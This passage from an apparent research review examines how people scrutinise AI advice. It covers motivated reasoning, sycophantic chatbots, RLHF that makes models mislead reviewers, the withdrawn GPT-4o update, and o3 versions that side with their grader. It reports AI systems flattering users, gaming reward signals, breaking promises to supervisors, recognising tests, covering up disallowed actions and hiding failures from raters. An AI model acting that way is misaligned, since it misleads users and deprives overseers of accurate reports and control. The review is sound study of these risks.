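This takes almost two minutes to reach 95%. So people with no preference would also wait much longer for bad news, provided they thought they were healthy. Similarly, people may turn over more cards for a student they like because they expect likeable people to be clever.

Extra scrutiny therefore doesn't by itself show a motive. When Edwards and Smith (1996) studied how people evaluate arguments, psychologists already widely accepted that people scrutinize arguments against their beliefs more than arguments for them. *Motivated Reasoning (2000)* reports two experiments that came closer to isolating preference. Researchers induced people to favour a brand to a greater or lesser degree, then showed them a message that agreed or conflicted with that preference. People processed the conflicting message more systematically. They couldn't have arrived with the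 preference, but whatever made them like the brand may also have given them beliefs about it.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested whether people follow an algorithm more readily when its advice fits a stereotype. Participants in the Netherlands played school board members who had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation from the personnel department and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The researchers described the score as 95% accurate and attributed it at random to a machine-learning algorithm or human consultants.

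The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which of the two to go by. Most went by the written evaluation, whoever had supposedly produced the score:

| Share who let the lowest-scoring teacher go | Score from algorithm | Score from consultants |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (605 members of the public) | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Study 2 (904 members of the public) | 10.8% | 9.5% |
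| Study 3 (1,345 civil servants) | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The differences in the first two studies could easily be due to chance. In the third, civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less than they followed the consultants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no automation bias in any of the studies. They tested for it by checking whether people were more willing to follow a machine than a person when the same evidence contradicted the advice.

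In studies 2 and 3, the researchers also gave the lowest-scoring teacher either a typical Dutch surname or the surname El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. They analysed the answers of participants of Dutch descent, 792 of them in study 2. In that study, 12.3% let her go when her name was El Amrani and 8.6% when it was Dutch. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this tendency to follow advice more when it matches a stereotype selective adherence. The effect did not differ significantly between advice from the algorithm and advice from the consultants. With the name El Amrani, the raw share who let her go rose from 10.6% to 11.6% for the algorithm and from 6.2% to 12.9% for the consultants, so most of the evidence comes from advice that participants attributed to people.

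The evidence is also thin. The percentages correspond to about 47 people out of 383 and 35 out of 409. The difference is significant in the one-sided test the researchers had planned (p = .042) but not in a two-sided one (p = .083). In addition, 7–8% of participants let go the third teacher, who had neither the lowest score nor the worst evaluation. If careless or idiosyncratic choices fell as often on the lowest-scoring teacher, only a few per cent of participants were following the score.

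Among the civil servants, the pattern reversed. Only 5.0% let the teacher go when she had the Moroccan surname, compared with 8.3% when she had a Dutch one. They answered in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authorities had used an algorithm that flagged applicants for closer checks based partly on nationality, and officials had wrongly accused many families of fraud, often families of foreign descent. A third of the civil servants mentioned the case when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms.

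Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. They say participants may also have wanted to appear unprejudiced, particularly since the panel that invited them had links to the government. Civil servants may differ from the general public in other ways, so comparing the two studies can't isolate the scandal's effect. There is better evidence that the scandal explains the distrust of the algorithm. Among the 498 civil servants who hadn't known that public bodies use algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the consultants, a difference that could be due to chance.

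Alon-Barkat and Busuioc review research on American courts that also found selective adherence. Kentucky judges were more likely to override an algorithm's low risk score for a black defendant than a similar score for a white one. In experiments, lay participants followed risk scores more when the scores were high for a black defendant or low for a white one. These studies did not compare algorithmic advice with human advice.

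The researchers call selective adherence a form of motivated reasoning, but it can also come from a stereotype, which is a belief rather than a motive. A participant who thinks Moroccan-Dutch teachers are worse at their jobs will find El Amrani's low score more credible, even without wanting her to fail. The Dutch studies also measured only whom participants chose. The researchers did not compare how closely participants read the one small table that held everything they needed.

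### Advice that matches a first guess

In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) did record how long people took. For each of eight short descriptions of a patient's symptoms, 81 participants picked one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence. A recorded AI voice then recommended either the same diagnosis or a different one, and participants decided again. They changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of trials when the AI contradicted them and in 1.2% when it agreed. Their confidence rose after agreement and hardly changed after contradiction. Whether the voice sounded human or mechanical made no detectable difference.

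The researchers interpret this as confirmation bias, but an unbiased person could behave the same way. Suppose a participant thinks diagnosis A is 60% likely and B and C 20% each, and expects the AI to be right 70% of the time and otherwise to name either wrong diagnosis equally often. If the AI recommends A, the chance of A rises to 87.5%. If it recommends B, B becomes the most likely at 54%, so the participant should switch to B, with slightly less confidence than they first had in A. Agreement gives nobody a reason to switch, so the gap between 1.2% and 45.7% is little evidence of bias.

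To show bias, the researchers would have had to compare people's revisions with how often the AI was right. They couldn't, because they had not scored the diagnoses for correctness. People kept their own answer in more than half of the trials where the AI contradicted them, which could have been stubbornness or good judgement.

Participants took longer to decide after a contradiction, which is the closest the study comes to measuring scrutiny. But they had nothing to look up, and they may have spent some of the extra time choosing another answer. Because the patients were invented, participants also had little reason to prefer one diagnosis to another. That makes the study a fairly clean test of belief, but it can't show how reviewers respond when the chest pain is their own and the AI says it is only heartburn.

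Professionals favor advice that agrees with them too. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite an experiment in which mental-health professionals and students made a preliminary diagnosis before seeing an AI's recommendation. They trusted the recommendation more, and were more likely to accept it, if it matched their own diagnosis. This is sensible to the extent that the clinician's first diagnosis is evidence about the patient. It becomes risky when the clinician and the AI tend to make the same mistakes, because their agreement is then much weaker evidence than it seems.

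### AI that takes the user's side

In those experiments, the researchers decided whether the advice would suit the reviewer. Real chatbots often agree with users or flatter them without anyone arranging it. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy, and it results partly from how developers train the models.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 AI models on requests for personal advice. One set of requests was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts where the forum had voted that the poster was in the wrong. On average, the models told the poster they were not at fault in 51% of these cases.

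In an experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of a chatbot. The sycophantic version endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, and the other endorsed them less often. After eight rounds of conversation, people who used the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than people who used the other, and were about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Both differences were larger in a second experiment, in which 804 people read a response to an imagined dispute.

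People who used the sycophantic version also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Batista and Griffiths (2026) report in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that these people considered it less biased as well. This matters for review because suspicion of bias is a common reason to check a source. But Cheng and colleagues measured opinions, intentions and trust, not whether people reread the messages they had quarrelled over or asked a friend for a second opinion.

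It is also unclear whether people agreed with the chatbot because they wanted to be in the right. The sycophantic version mentioned the other person and their perspective less often, so users may have felt more justified because they heard less of the case against them.

Batista and Griffiths summarize similar results from Rathje and colleagues (2025). Short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and made them think of themselves as more intelligent and empathetic. They, too, rated the agreeable answers as higher quality. This study also measured attitudes and liking.

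Users can like an assistant less when it resists their mistakes. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave the same OpenAI model four sets of instructions. One told it to put accuracy before agreement, one made it mildly sycophantic, one made it strongly sycophantic, and one left its usual behaviour unchanged. They asked each version factual questions, then repeatedly pressed it to accept a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version gave correct answers 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%.

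Naveed and Fain then had 200 people use one of the versions to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard. Another 198 used a version to get feedback on emails they had written. People found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and trusted it less than the ordinary version. Making the model more sycophantic than usual did not significantly raise its ratings.

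People were probably reacting to being disagreed with rather than to accuracy itself. The policy questions had no correct answer, and the accuracy figures come from separate tests that participants never saw. The versions didn't differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions or in the quality of their final emails, though with about 50 people per version, the researchers could have missed moderate effects. People who talked to the accuracy-first version were more likely to lose confidence in their opinion than those who talked to the ordinary one. The study measures approval and changes of mind, but not whether people checked what the AI told them.

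The most useful experiment on what people do with agreeable advice is a small one. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) had 24 students who were new to machine learning fix two faulty training programs, each with four planted errors. Each student used a sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other. If a student wrongly blamed a harmless setting, for example, the sycophantic chatbot would agree and the other would correct the mistake.

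The students relied on the two chatbots about equally overall. With the sycophantic one, they spent more time following unhelpful advice, corrected fewer of their misconceptions and produced worse programs. Yet they rated the two as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% noticed no difference between them.

Here the researchers recorded behaviour, and their results support the worry that people miss errors that echo their own. But the results don't establish that agreement made the students less careful. The sycophantic chatbot gave more bad advice, so a student who checked both chatbots equally badly would still have done worse with that one. To test that, the researchers would have had to give everyone the same bad advice, sometimes as support for the student's own idea and sometimes as an objection to it.

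### Bad news from a machine

If people check unwelcome conclusions harder, rejected job applicants should scrutinize the decision more than successful ones. But this may depend on who made the decision. Chao and Choi (2026) describe an employee who misses out on a promotion and starts to question the manager's judgement or suspect office politics. An AI has no office friendships, so the same employee may find less to suspect in its decision.

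*For me or against me?* reports six experiments with 2,794 participants. According to the HKUST Business Review, participants imagined themselves in a workplace dispute, such as one over a colleague taking credit for their work, with a bonus or promotion at stake. They then learned that a human manager or an AI had decided for or against them. They thought a favorable decision was fair whoever made it, but they thought an unfavorable one was fairer, and reacted less negatively, when it came from the AI.

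Participants saw the AI as unemotional, which helps explain the difference. Reminders that AI can be biased reduced the difference, so it seems to depend on what people believe about machines. A company that stresses the impartiality of its software might therefore receive fewer complaints about the software's mistakes.

The pattern resembles that of the Greek teachers, who raised a harsh grade less when they thought an AI had given it. But the teachers were grading someone else's work, while these participants imagined a loss of their own. Choi and Chao also measured perceived fairness and reactions to the decision, not how well people find errors in it, and someone can think a decision is fair and still ask to see the figures behind it.

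### Growing surer without a motive

Batista and Griffiths show that sycophantic AI can mislead even a person who wants only the truth. In their model, the person forms a hypothesis from some evidence and tells it to a chatbot. The chatbot offers examples that fit the hypothesis, and the person assumes they are a fair sample of the world.

The model is easiest to follow with a version of Peter Wason's 1960 puzzle, in which people try to work out the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6. Suppose the rule is "any three even numbers", but after seeing 2-4-6, people give that rule a 40% probability and "even numbers that go up by two" a 60% probability. Suppose also that 60% of people tell the chatbot the second rule, and that a random set of three even numbers goes up by two only 2% of the time.

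A sycophantic chatbot answers those 60% with something like 8-10-12. Such an example is certain if numbers must go up by two and has a 2% chance if any even numbers will do. By Bayes' rule, their confidence in the wrong rule jumps from 60% to almost 99%. An unbiased chatbot would usually show them something like 14-4-38, which proves them wrong.

The people who proposed the right rule mostly get examples that confirm it, and become certain too. Averaged over everyone, belief in each rule stays where it was:

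average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀),

where h is a rule, d₀ is the original evidence and d₁ is the chatbot's example. In the puzzle, the average probability of the wrong rule is still 60%. Nearly everyone has become surer, and as a group they are no closer to the truth.

To test this, Batista and Griffiths had 557 people try to discover the rule "all three numbers must be even" with a chatbot's help. In each of three rounds, participants proposed a rule and rated their confidence in it. They saw new numbers after each of the first two rounds, and the researchers varied how the chatbot chose those numbers.

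| Numbers the chatbot showed | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to break the participant's rule | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the participant's rule | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default chatbot, with no instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The default chatbot's users did about as badly as those who saw only confirming examples. Users of a fifth version, which the researchers told to praise participants and make them feel intelligent, had a discovery rate of 11.8%. Flattery therefore can't explain the default chatbot's poor result, which probably came from the choice of examples.

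Nobody has a personal stake in whether numbers go up by two, so people can't have held on to the wrong rule because they wanted to be right about something important. When they saw random numbers that didn't fit their rule, their confidence fell sharply. They seem to have been quite willing to give up a mistaken idea, but the default chatbot gave them little reason to.

More people dropped out of the random-number group, where 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those who saw confirming numbers. Even if none of the dropouts had found the rule, the group's discovery rate would have been about 25%, still roughly four times the default chatbot's. The model fits the results less well for examples chosen to break a participant's rule. These did not raise discovery significantly above the confirming examples, perhaps because 2-8-14 refutes "goes up by two" but is consistent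 with "increasing even numbers".

A reviewer who asks a sycophantic chatbot for more examples has almost no chance of exposing an error, even though asking feels like testing the idea. In the formula for confidence after a search that finds nothing, d is close to zero, so confidence should hardly rise. Participants became more confident anyway. They may have misjudged how the chatbot chose its examples, a mistake they could make without wanting the idea to be true.

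### How to tell a wish from a belief

The rule-discovery experiment shows that people can become overconfident without a motive, but motives may still affect them when they care about the answer. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) lists how to separate motivated reasoning from other processes as one of the field's three main open questions.

One approach is to study topics on which people have no prior beliefs. People who judge new information only by what they already believe should have no systematic reason to disagree about these topics. But the Cultural Cognition Project points out that supporters of different parties should still disagree about them if they judge information by what suits their political side.

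Alexander Coppock's *Persuasion in Parallel* challenges this view, arguing that persuasive information moves everyone's opinions in the same direction and by about the same amount. If so, people who want opposite conclusions still give the same evidence similar weight, and much apparent motivated reasoning just reflects different starting opinions. But this research concerns how far opinions move after people receive a message, so it leaves open whether people look equally hard for faults when they can choose how much to check.

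An experiment on AI review could separate what reviewers want to be true from what they expect to be true by randomly assigning which answer they want. Participants would receive obscure questions with two possible answers, A or B, and first state how likely they think each is. A coin toss would then decide which answer, if true, earns them €10, regardless of what they say. An AI would then answer the question, with planted errors equally common in welcome and unwelcome answers, and software would record which sources participants opened. They would get a separate reward for judging correctly, so nobody could gain by giving a false verdict.

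If people checked more and caught more errors when the AI's answer cost them the €10, their wish for a different answer would have to be the cause, because the coin toss can't have changed their beliefs about the question. If their checking depended only on the probabilities they had stated beforehand, prior belief would be enough to explain it. None of the AI experiments in this section both randomly assigned which answer people wished for and recorded their checking.

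Such an experiment must also keep L, the loss from accepting an error, the same for welcome and unwelcome answers, because in many real cases it differs. Someone who wrongly believes a clean medical test may go without treatment, while someone who wrongly believes a bad one will probably be tested again. A person who cared only about consequences might therefore check good news more carefully, which is the opposite of what Ditto and Lopez observed.

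### When a personal stake makes people look harder

People don't always review badly when an output concerns them. Kunda distinguishes wanting to reach a particular conclusion from wanting to be accurate. People who want to be accurate reason with more effort, attend to the relevant information more carefully and process it more deeply. Hutmacher and colleagues note that someone can want both strongly at once.

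A patient who asks an AI to explain a biopsy report hopes to read that the lump is harmless, which inclines them to accept that answer. But they also have more to lose than anyone if it is wrong, which gives them a reason to check. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, people said they would skip checking when a matter had no personal relevance, so people may often check only because they have a personal stake.

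On this reasoning, scrutiny should be weakest when the reviewer likes the answer and someone else would bear the loss from an error. A manager reads in an AI-written summary that a project is on schedule, and forwards it to the team that will have to work weekends if it isn't. The manager likes the answer and has little to lose if it is wrong, at least until the deadline passes. Had the manager read instead that their own department was causing a delay, they would have had more reason to check the underlying figures, because the answer would have been unwelcome and an error would have hurt them.

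## Models trained on human approval

A reviewer who lets an error through usually harms only the people who rely on that output. But when a paid rater or a chatbot user approves an answer, the AI's developer may train the model on that approval, and a mistake can then affect many later outputs.

### From ratings to rewards

RLHF usually starts with a model that developers have already trained to imitate good answers. It then has three steps:

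1. People rate the model's outputs or choose the better of two.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those verdicts.
3. The first model writes many more outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

Developers use a reward model because it would take people too long to score every output in the third step. Reward models commonly assume that the chance of a rater preferring output A to output B is

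1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Suppose 70% of raters prefer a well-argued wrong answer to a clumsy right one. The wrong answer then gets a score about 0.85 higher, and training makes answers like it more common. The reward model learns only from verdicts, so a wrong output that raters accept earns the same reward as a right one.

Training can therefore raise approval in two ways. As in the formula for the rejection rate, let b be the share of outputs that are faulty, m the miss rate and f the share of sound outputs that reviewers reject. Then

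approval rate = (1 − b) × (1 − f) + b × m.

Suppose half the outputs are faulty, and reviewers accept 30% of the faulty ones and 70% of the sound ones, so they approve 50% overall. Training could raise approval to 60% by halving the number of faulty outputs, or by leaving the errors in place and making the faulty outputs convincing enough that reviewers accept half of them.

Lowering b by one percentage point raises the approval rate by 1 − f − m points, or 0.4 points in this example. If reviewers can't tell sound outputs from faulty ones, they accept both equally often, so 1 − f equals m and better accuracy does not raise the approval rate.

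Random mistakes do less damage than mistakes that raters share, because they shrink the differences between scores without reversing them. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) randomly flipped some of the preferences used to train two small reward models. Flipping 16% of the labels in one model and 33% in the other halved the average difference in score between preferred and rejected answers. The damage was much worse when the flips fell on the comparisons raters are least sure about.

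The usual quality check measures how often a reward model picks the preferred answer from a pair, and it hardly detects the damage from flipped labels. With 10% of labels flipped, the smaller reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

Raters' preferences can also be less settled than the method assumes. Wu had 50 paid raters choose between pairs of AI responses and then explain each choice. In 200 cases, the explanation page showed the rejected response as the chosen one, and raters reported the swap only 9% of the time. This suggests that many of the choices were weakly held, though some raters may have noticed the swap and said nothing. The result isn't an error rate for ordinary ratings, where responses aren't swapped.

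### Reviewers before and after training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the first systematic test of whether RLHF unintentionally makes a model's errors harder for people to catch. In earlier studies of misleading AI, researchers had deliberately prompted or trained models to mislead.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five reviewers with experience of such questions, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on tests they wrote.

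For each task, reviewers judged the model's outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions. They didn't know which version they were judging and never saw the same question twice. The correct answers came from reviewers who had no time limit and, for the programs, from an average of 34 tests per problem.

The researchers tried two rewards for reading questions. One came from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers, and the other from people's judgments of arguments about this kind of question. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated reviewers in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Passing the two tests matched reviewers' verdicts almost as well as the reviewers' verdicts matched one another (correlations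 of 0.59 and 0.63).

| | Rise in approval | Verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose, but the outputs were hardly more correct. The last column shows the miss rate, which the researchers calculated only for questions the model got wrong both before and after training. The rise in the miss rate therefore doesn't come from a change in which questions the model got wrong.

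The miss rate rose by 18 to 24 percentage points after the model was trained, even though reviewers put in at least as much effort. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes for both versions of the model. On the programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Most reviewers made more mistakes after the model was trained (71–76% on the reading task and nine of the ten programmers), so a few gullible people did not cause the result.

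Reviewers also became more confident in their mistakes. After the model's training, they more often rated wrong answers on the reading task as 100% likely to be right. For wrong programs, the increase was mainly in ratings of 75%, perhaps because programmers know how easy it is to miss a bug. The payment scheme discouraged people from answering "unsure", so these figures aren't reliable as probabilities.

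In general, the trained model's wrong answers came with more consistent arguments and evidence that looked more convincing. Its faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the tests reviewers thought to write.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness, using the known answers and the full sets of tests. Reviewers judged the models' outputs on 160 of the questions. The models became more accurate, and the miss rate rose much less than it had with the flawed rewards. On programming, reviewers' confidence also became a better predictor of whether a program was correct.

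This suggests that flaws in the reward caused the effect, rather than reinforcement learning itself. The evidence is clearer for programming than for reading, where the control rewarded the choice of answer but not the argument. As a result, the arguments were often unconvincing and left reviewers unsure. Reviewers might have missed more errors if the researchers had rewarded both correct answers and persuasive arguments.

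### A replication with the full passage

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this experiment and found serious problems in its code. In the reading task, the reward model received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but not the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The term 1 − f − m in the formula above was therefore close to zero.

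The model in training received the passage, but the code cut it off after a few hundred words. GPT-4o classified about 88% of the shortened passages as lacking enough information to answer the question. The model therefore had little chance of becoming more accurate, and accuracy would have added almost nothing to its reward anyway. In the re-run, the trained models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

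Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward, but gave both models the full passage. They also replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had gone from about 52% to 50%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The original pattern may therefore also have depended on the older model or its instructions.

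The new run had no human reviewers, so it doesn't show whether the model's remaining errors became more convincing, which can happen even as a model makes fewer errors. If the miss rate had risen as much as in the original, from 46.7% to 70.2%, the share of all answers that were wrong and accepted would still have fallen, from 24% (0.51 × 0.467) to 20% (0.28 × 0.702). People would have been better off overall, even though they caught a smaller share of the errors.

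Wen and colleagues replied that they had made the reward model flawed on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article, and that truncation is common in practice. They said they had never rewarded the model for deceiving human reviewers. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper mentions neither the missing passage nor the truncation, and that judges in the earlier work it followed had aids such as a tool for verifying quotations. A commenter on the LessWrong forum version of *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* adds that other researchers have cited the experiment as an example of misalignment arising naturally.

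The reply is somewhat persuasive, because raters often judge summaries of documents they haven't read. The experiment is decent evidence of what happens when neither the reward nor the model has access to the facts, but poor evidence of the effect's size in a well-built system.

The programming result has held up better, although nobody has repeated the experiment. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They measured the starting model's accuracy at 35%, similar to the original figure. With 65% of programs wrong, the 18-point rise in the miss rate would by itself add about 12 points to approval, which is most of the 14.3-point rise that Wen and colleagues found.

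Reviewers with more time or skill might have done better. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or well over 3,000 words, which few people can read in three minutes. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't vary reviewers' time or ability. But they had already dropped 10 of the 45 people hired for reading and 10 of the 20 hired for programming, for reasons such as low accuracy, carelessness and cheating. The remaining reviewers may have been better than the untrained users who give companies many of their ratings and spend about a minute on each.

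Some separate evidence suggests that RLHF can increase both ratings and misleading language. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that, after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. In a test about marketplace products, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). But more misleading language doesn't necessarily mean that readers miss more errors.

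### The GPT-4o update that users liked

Despite their criticism, Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback has made real products misleading. Users rate answers to their own questions, while paid raters usually judge answers to someone else's. In April 2025, when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, OpenAI had to withdraw an update for a related problem, sycophancy, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

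The update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, reached all users on 25 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

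OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It says user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses."

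Before the launch, the company had three main kinds of evidence about the model's behaviour. Its automated tests looked good, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. A small trial suggested that users liked the new version. Some of the company's experts who tested the model by hand said it "felt" slightly off, but they didn't explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

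OpenAI launched the update because of positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call." The trial was a weak check on the new reward because both relied on users' approval. People who give a thumbs-up to answers that flatter them will probably also prefer the flattering model in a trial. The expert testers instead judged whether the model behaved as the company had intended, but they could offer only an impression, and the measurements all supported launching.

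Users' first reactions may also differ from their later ones. Willison (2025) quotes the company as admitting, "we focused too much on short-term feedback." The company has since promised to test for sycophancy before launches, and to block a launch over qualitative concerns even when user trials look good.

OpenAI published no figures and called its explanation an early assessment. It changed several things at once, including how the model used fresh data and its memory of past conversations, so the case can't show how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. The case is better evidence about the review process, in which users' approval outweighed the experts' doubts.

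### Later stages of o3 side with the grader

A model can learn to produce what raters like without any concept of a rater, because training reinforces habits that score well. It may instead learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that, which researchers call reward-seeking. The two kinds of model are hard to tell apart as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI separated them by changing what a model believed about its grader. The grader was an automated process that scores outputs, not a human rater. The researchers studied saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from one reinforcement learning run without safety training.

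They trained one copy of each version on invented documents, such as articles and memos, in which the grader rewards one thing and another party wants the opposite. A second copy got documents with the preferences reversed. The measure is

grader gap = how often a behaviour occurs when the grader rewards it and the other party opposes it − how often it occurs when the preferences are reversed.

The researchers didn't simply state the grader's preference in the instructions, because a capable model may recognise that as a test. They named two parties because a single preference would be ambiguous. A model that believes the grader likes double quotation marks may start using them because it has inferred that users like them too.

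In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it could complete its task only with that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| | Grader rewards finishing the task, OpenAI's leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

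The grader gap grew from 16 points in the early version to 78 in the late version. Before it read any documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as in the 87% condition. The documents therefore didn't make it more dishonest, but it became far more honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, about falsifying reports, also showed a small gap for the early version and a large one for the late version.

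The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), also covers four versions and 14 coding tests of harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. Choices between two parties other than the grader changed comparatively little, so the later versions hadn't just become more responsive to documents in general. The trend was clear in two of the four main coding tests and mixed in the other two.

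Højmark and colleagues checked the method on an open model that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that led it to cheat on programming tests. The grader gap on one harmless coding choice averaged 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. For a second cheating model, the gap rose much less, from 2 points to 15. This fits Redwood's impression that the second model had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

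The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The versions tested also lacked safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

The experiments also don't directly test the effect of human approval, because the researchers gave the models no beliefs about human raters. But the reward model in RLHF is a grader too, and it learns what to reward from people. A reward-seeking model might adapt to a new rater as soon as it learned what that rater checks, while a model that merely has habits raters like needs more training to adapt.

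## Whether misaligned outputs gather where people look least

The faults that reviewers miss, including misaligned outputs, could end up mostly where reviewers look least, even if neither the developers nor the model aims for this.

### Faults that survive review

Suppose an AI system produces 100 faulty outputs in each of two zones, and reviewers catch and remove 80% of them in one zone and 10% in the other. That leaves 20 faulty outputs in the well-checked zone and 90 in the less-checked one. The less-checked zone's share of the faulty outputs has risen from 50% to 82% (90 of 110).

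The numbers are only an illustration, but real catch rates can differ nearly as much. In the emissions experiment, reviewers rejected 82% of the values with wrong digits and 31% of those that broke a rule. At those rates, reviewers given 100 errors of each kind would miss 18 of the first and 69 of the second, so 79% of the remaining errors would be broken rules.

The calculation assumes that both zones start with the same number of faults. Sensible reviewers look harder where faults are common, which can cancel the effect. If the well-checked zone had started with 450 faults, 90 would have survived there too.

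### Faults that training leaves in place

Now suppose developers also train the model to stop doing what reviewers catch. Each round of training removes 80% of the faulty behaviour in the well-checked zone and 10% in the other. The table shows how many faults the model produces in each new batch of work, before anyone reviews it.

| Rounds of training | Well-checked zone | Less-checked zone | Share in less-checked zone |
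|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 | 20 | 90 | 82% |
| 2 | 4 | 81 | 95% |
| 3 | about 1 | about 73 | 99% |

This is also just arithmetic. It assumes that the catch rates stay the same, no new faults appear, and training in one zone does not affect the other.

The less-checked zone holds 99% of the faults in the fourth batch, but it has improved too, and the total has fallen from 200 faults to 74. The greater danger is that developers overestimate the progress. Reviewers catch 90 faults in the first batch and about 8 in the fourth, a drop of 91%, while the true number of faults falls by only 63%.

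The real effect of training could also be worse than in the table, because when a rater approves a faulty output, training makes similar outputs more likely. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the miss rate rose after training on flawed rewards.

### Models that can tell when people check

A model that could detect which of its outputs people check might behave well on those and worse on the rest. Reviewers would then find few faults however carefully they looked, and if they shifted their attention to other outputs, the model's behaviour might improve only on those.

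Some evidence supports parts of this idea. The later versions of o3 changed their behaviour according to their predictions of what the grader rewarded. Claude Sonnet 4.5, discussed in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, looked well aligned in Anthropic's tests partly because it identified them as tests. Both results make good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, but neither shows a model misbehaving because it predicts that no human will check its output.

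Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude and other AI systems have tried to cover up disallowed actions. Lindsey's team at Anthropic studies what happens inside models. This work is becoming more important because a model's written reasoning may reveal less than it used to. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down.

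### Raters who see only part of the work

Some of the best theory on how training could produce this clustering concerns raters who can't see everything a model did. An AI agent does much of its work in the background, and its rater may see only a log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that has to install two pieces of software. If the second installation fails, the agent can leave the error message in the log or suppress it. A rater who finds no mention of the second program has to guess whether the agent never tried to install it or hid a failure.

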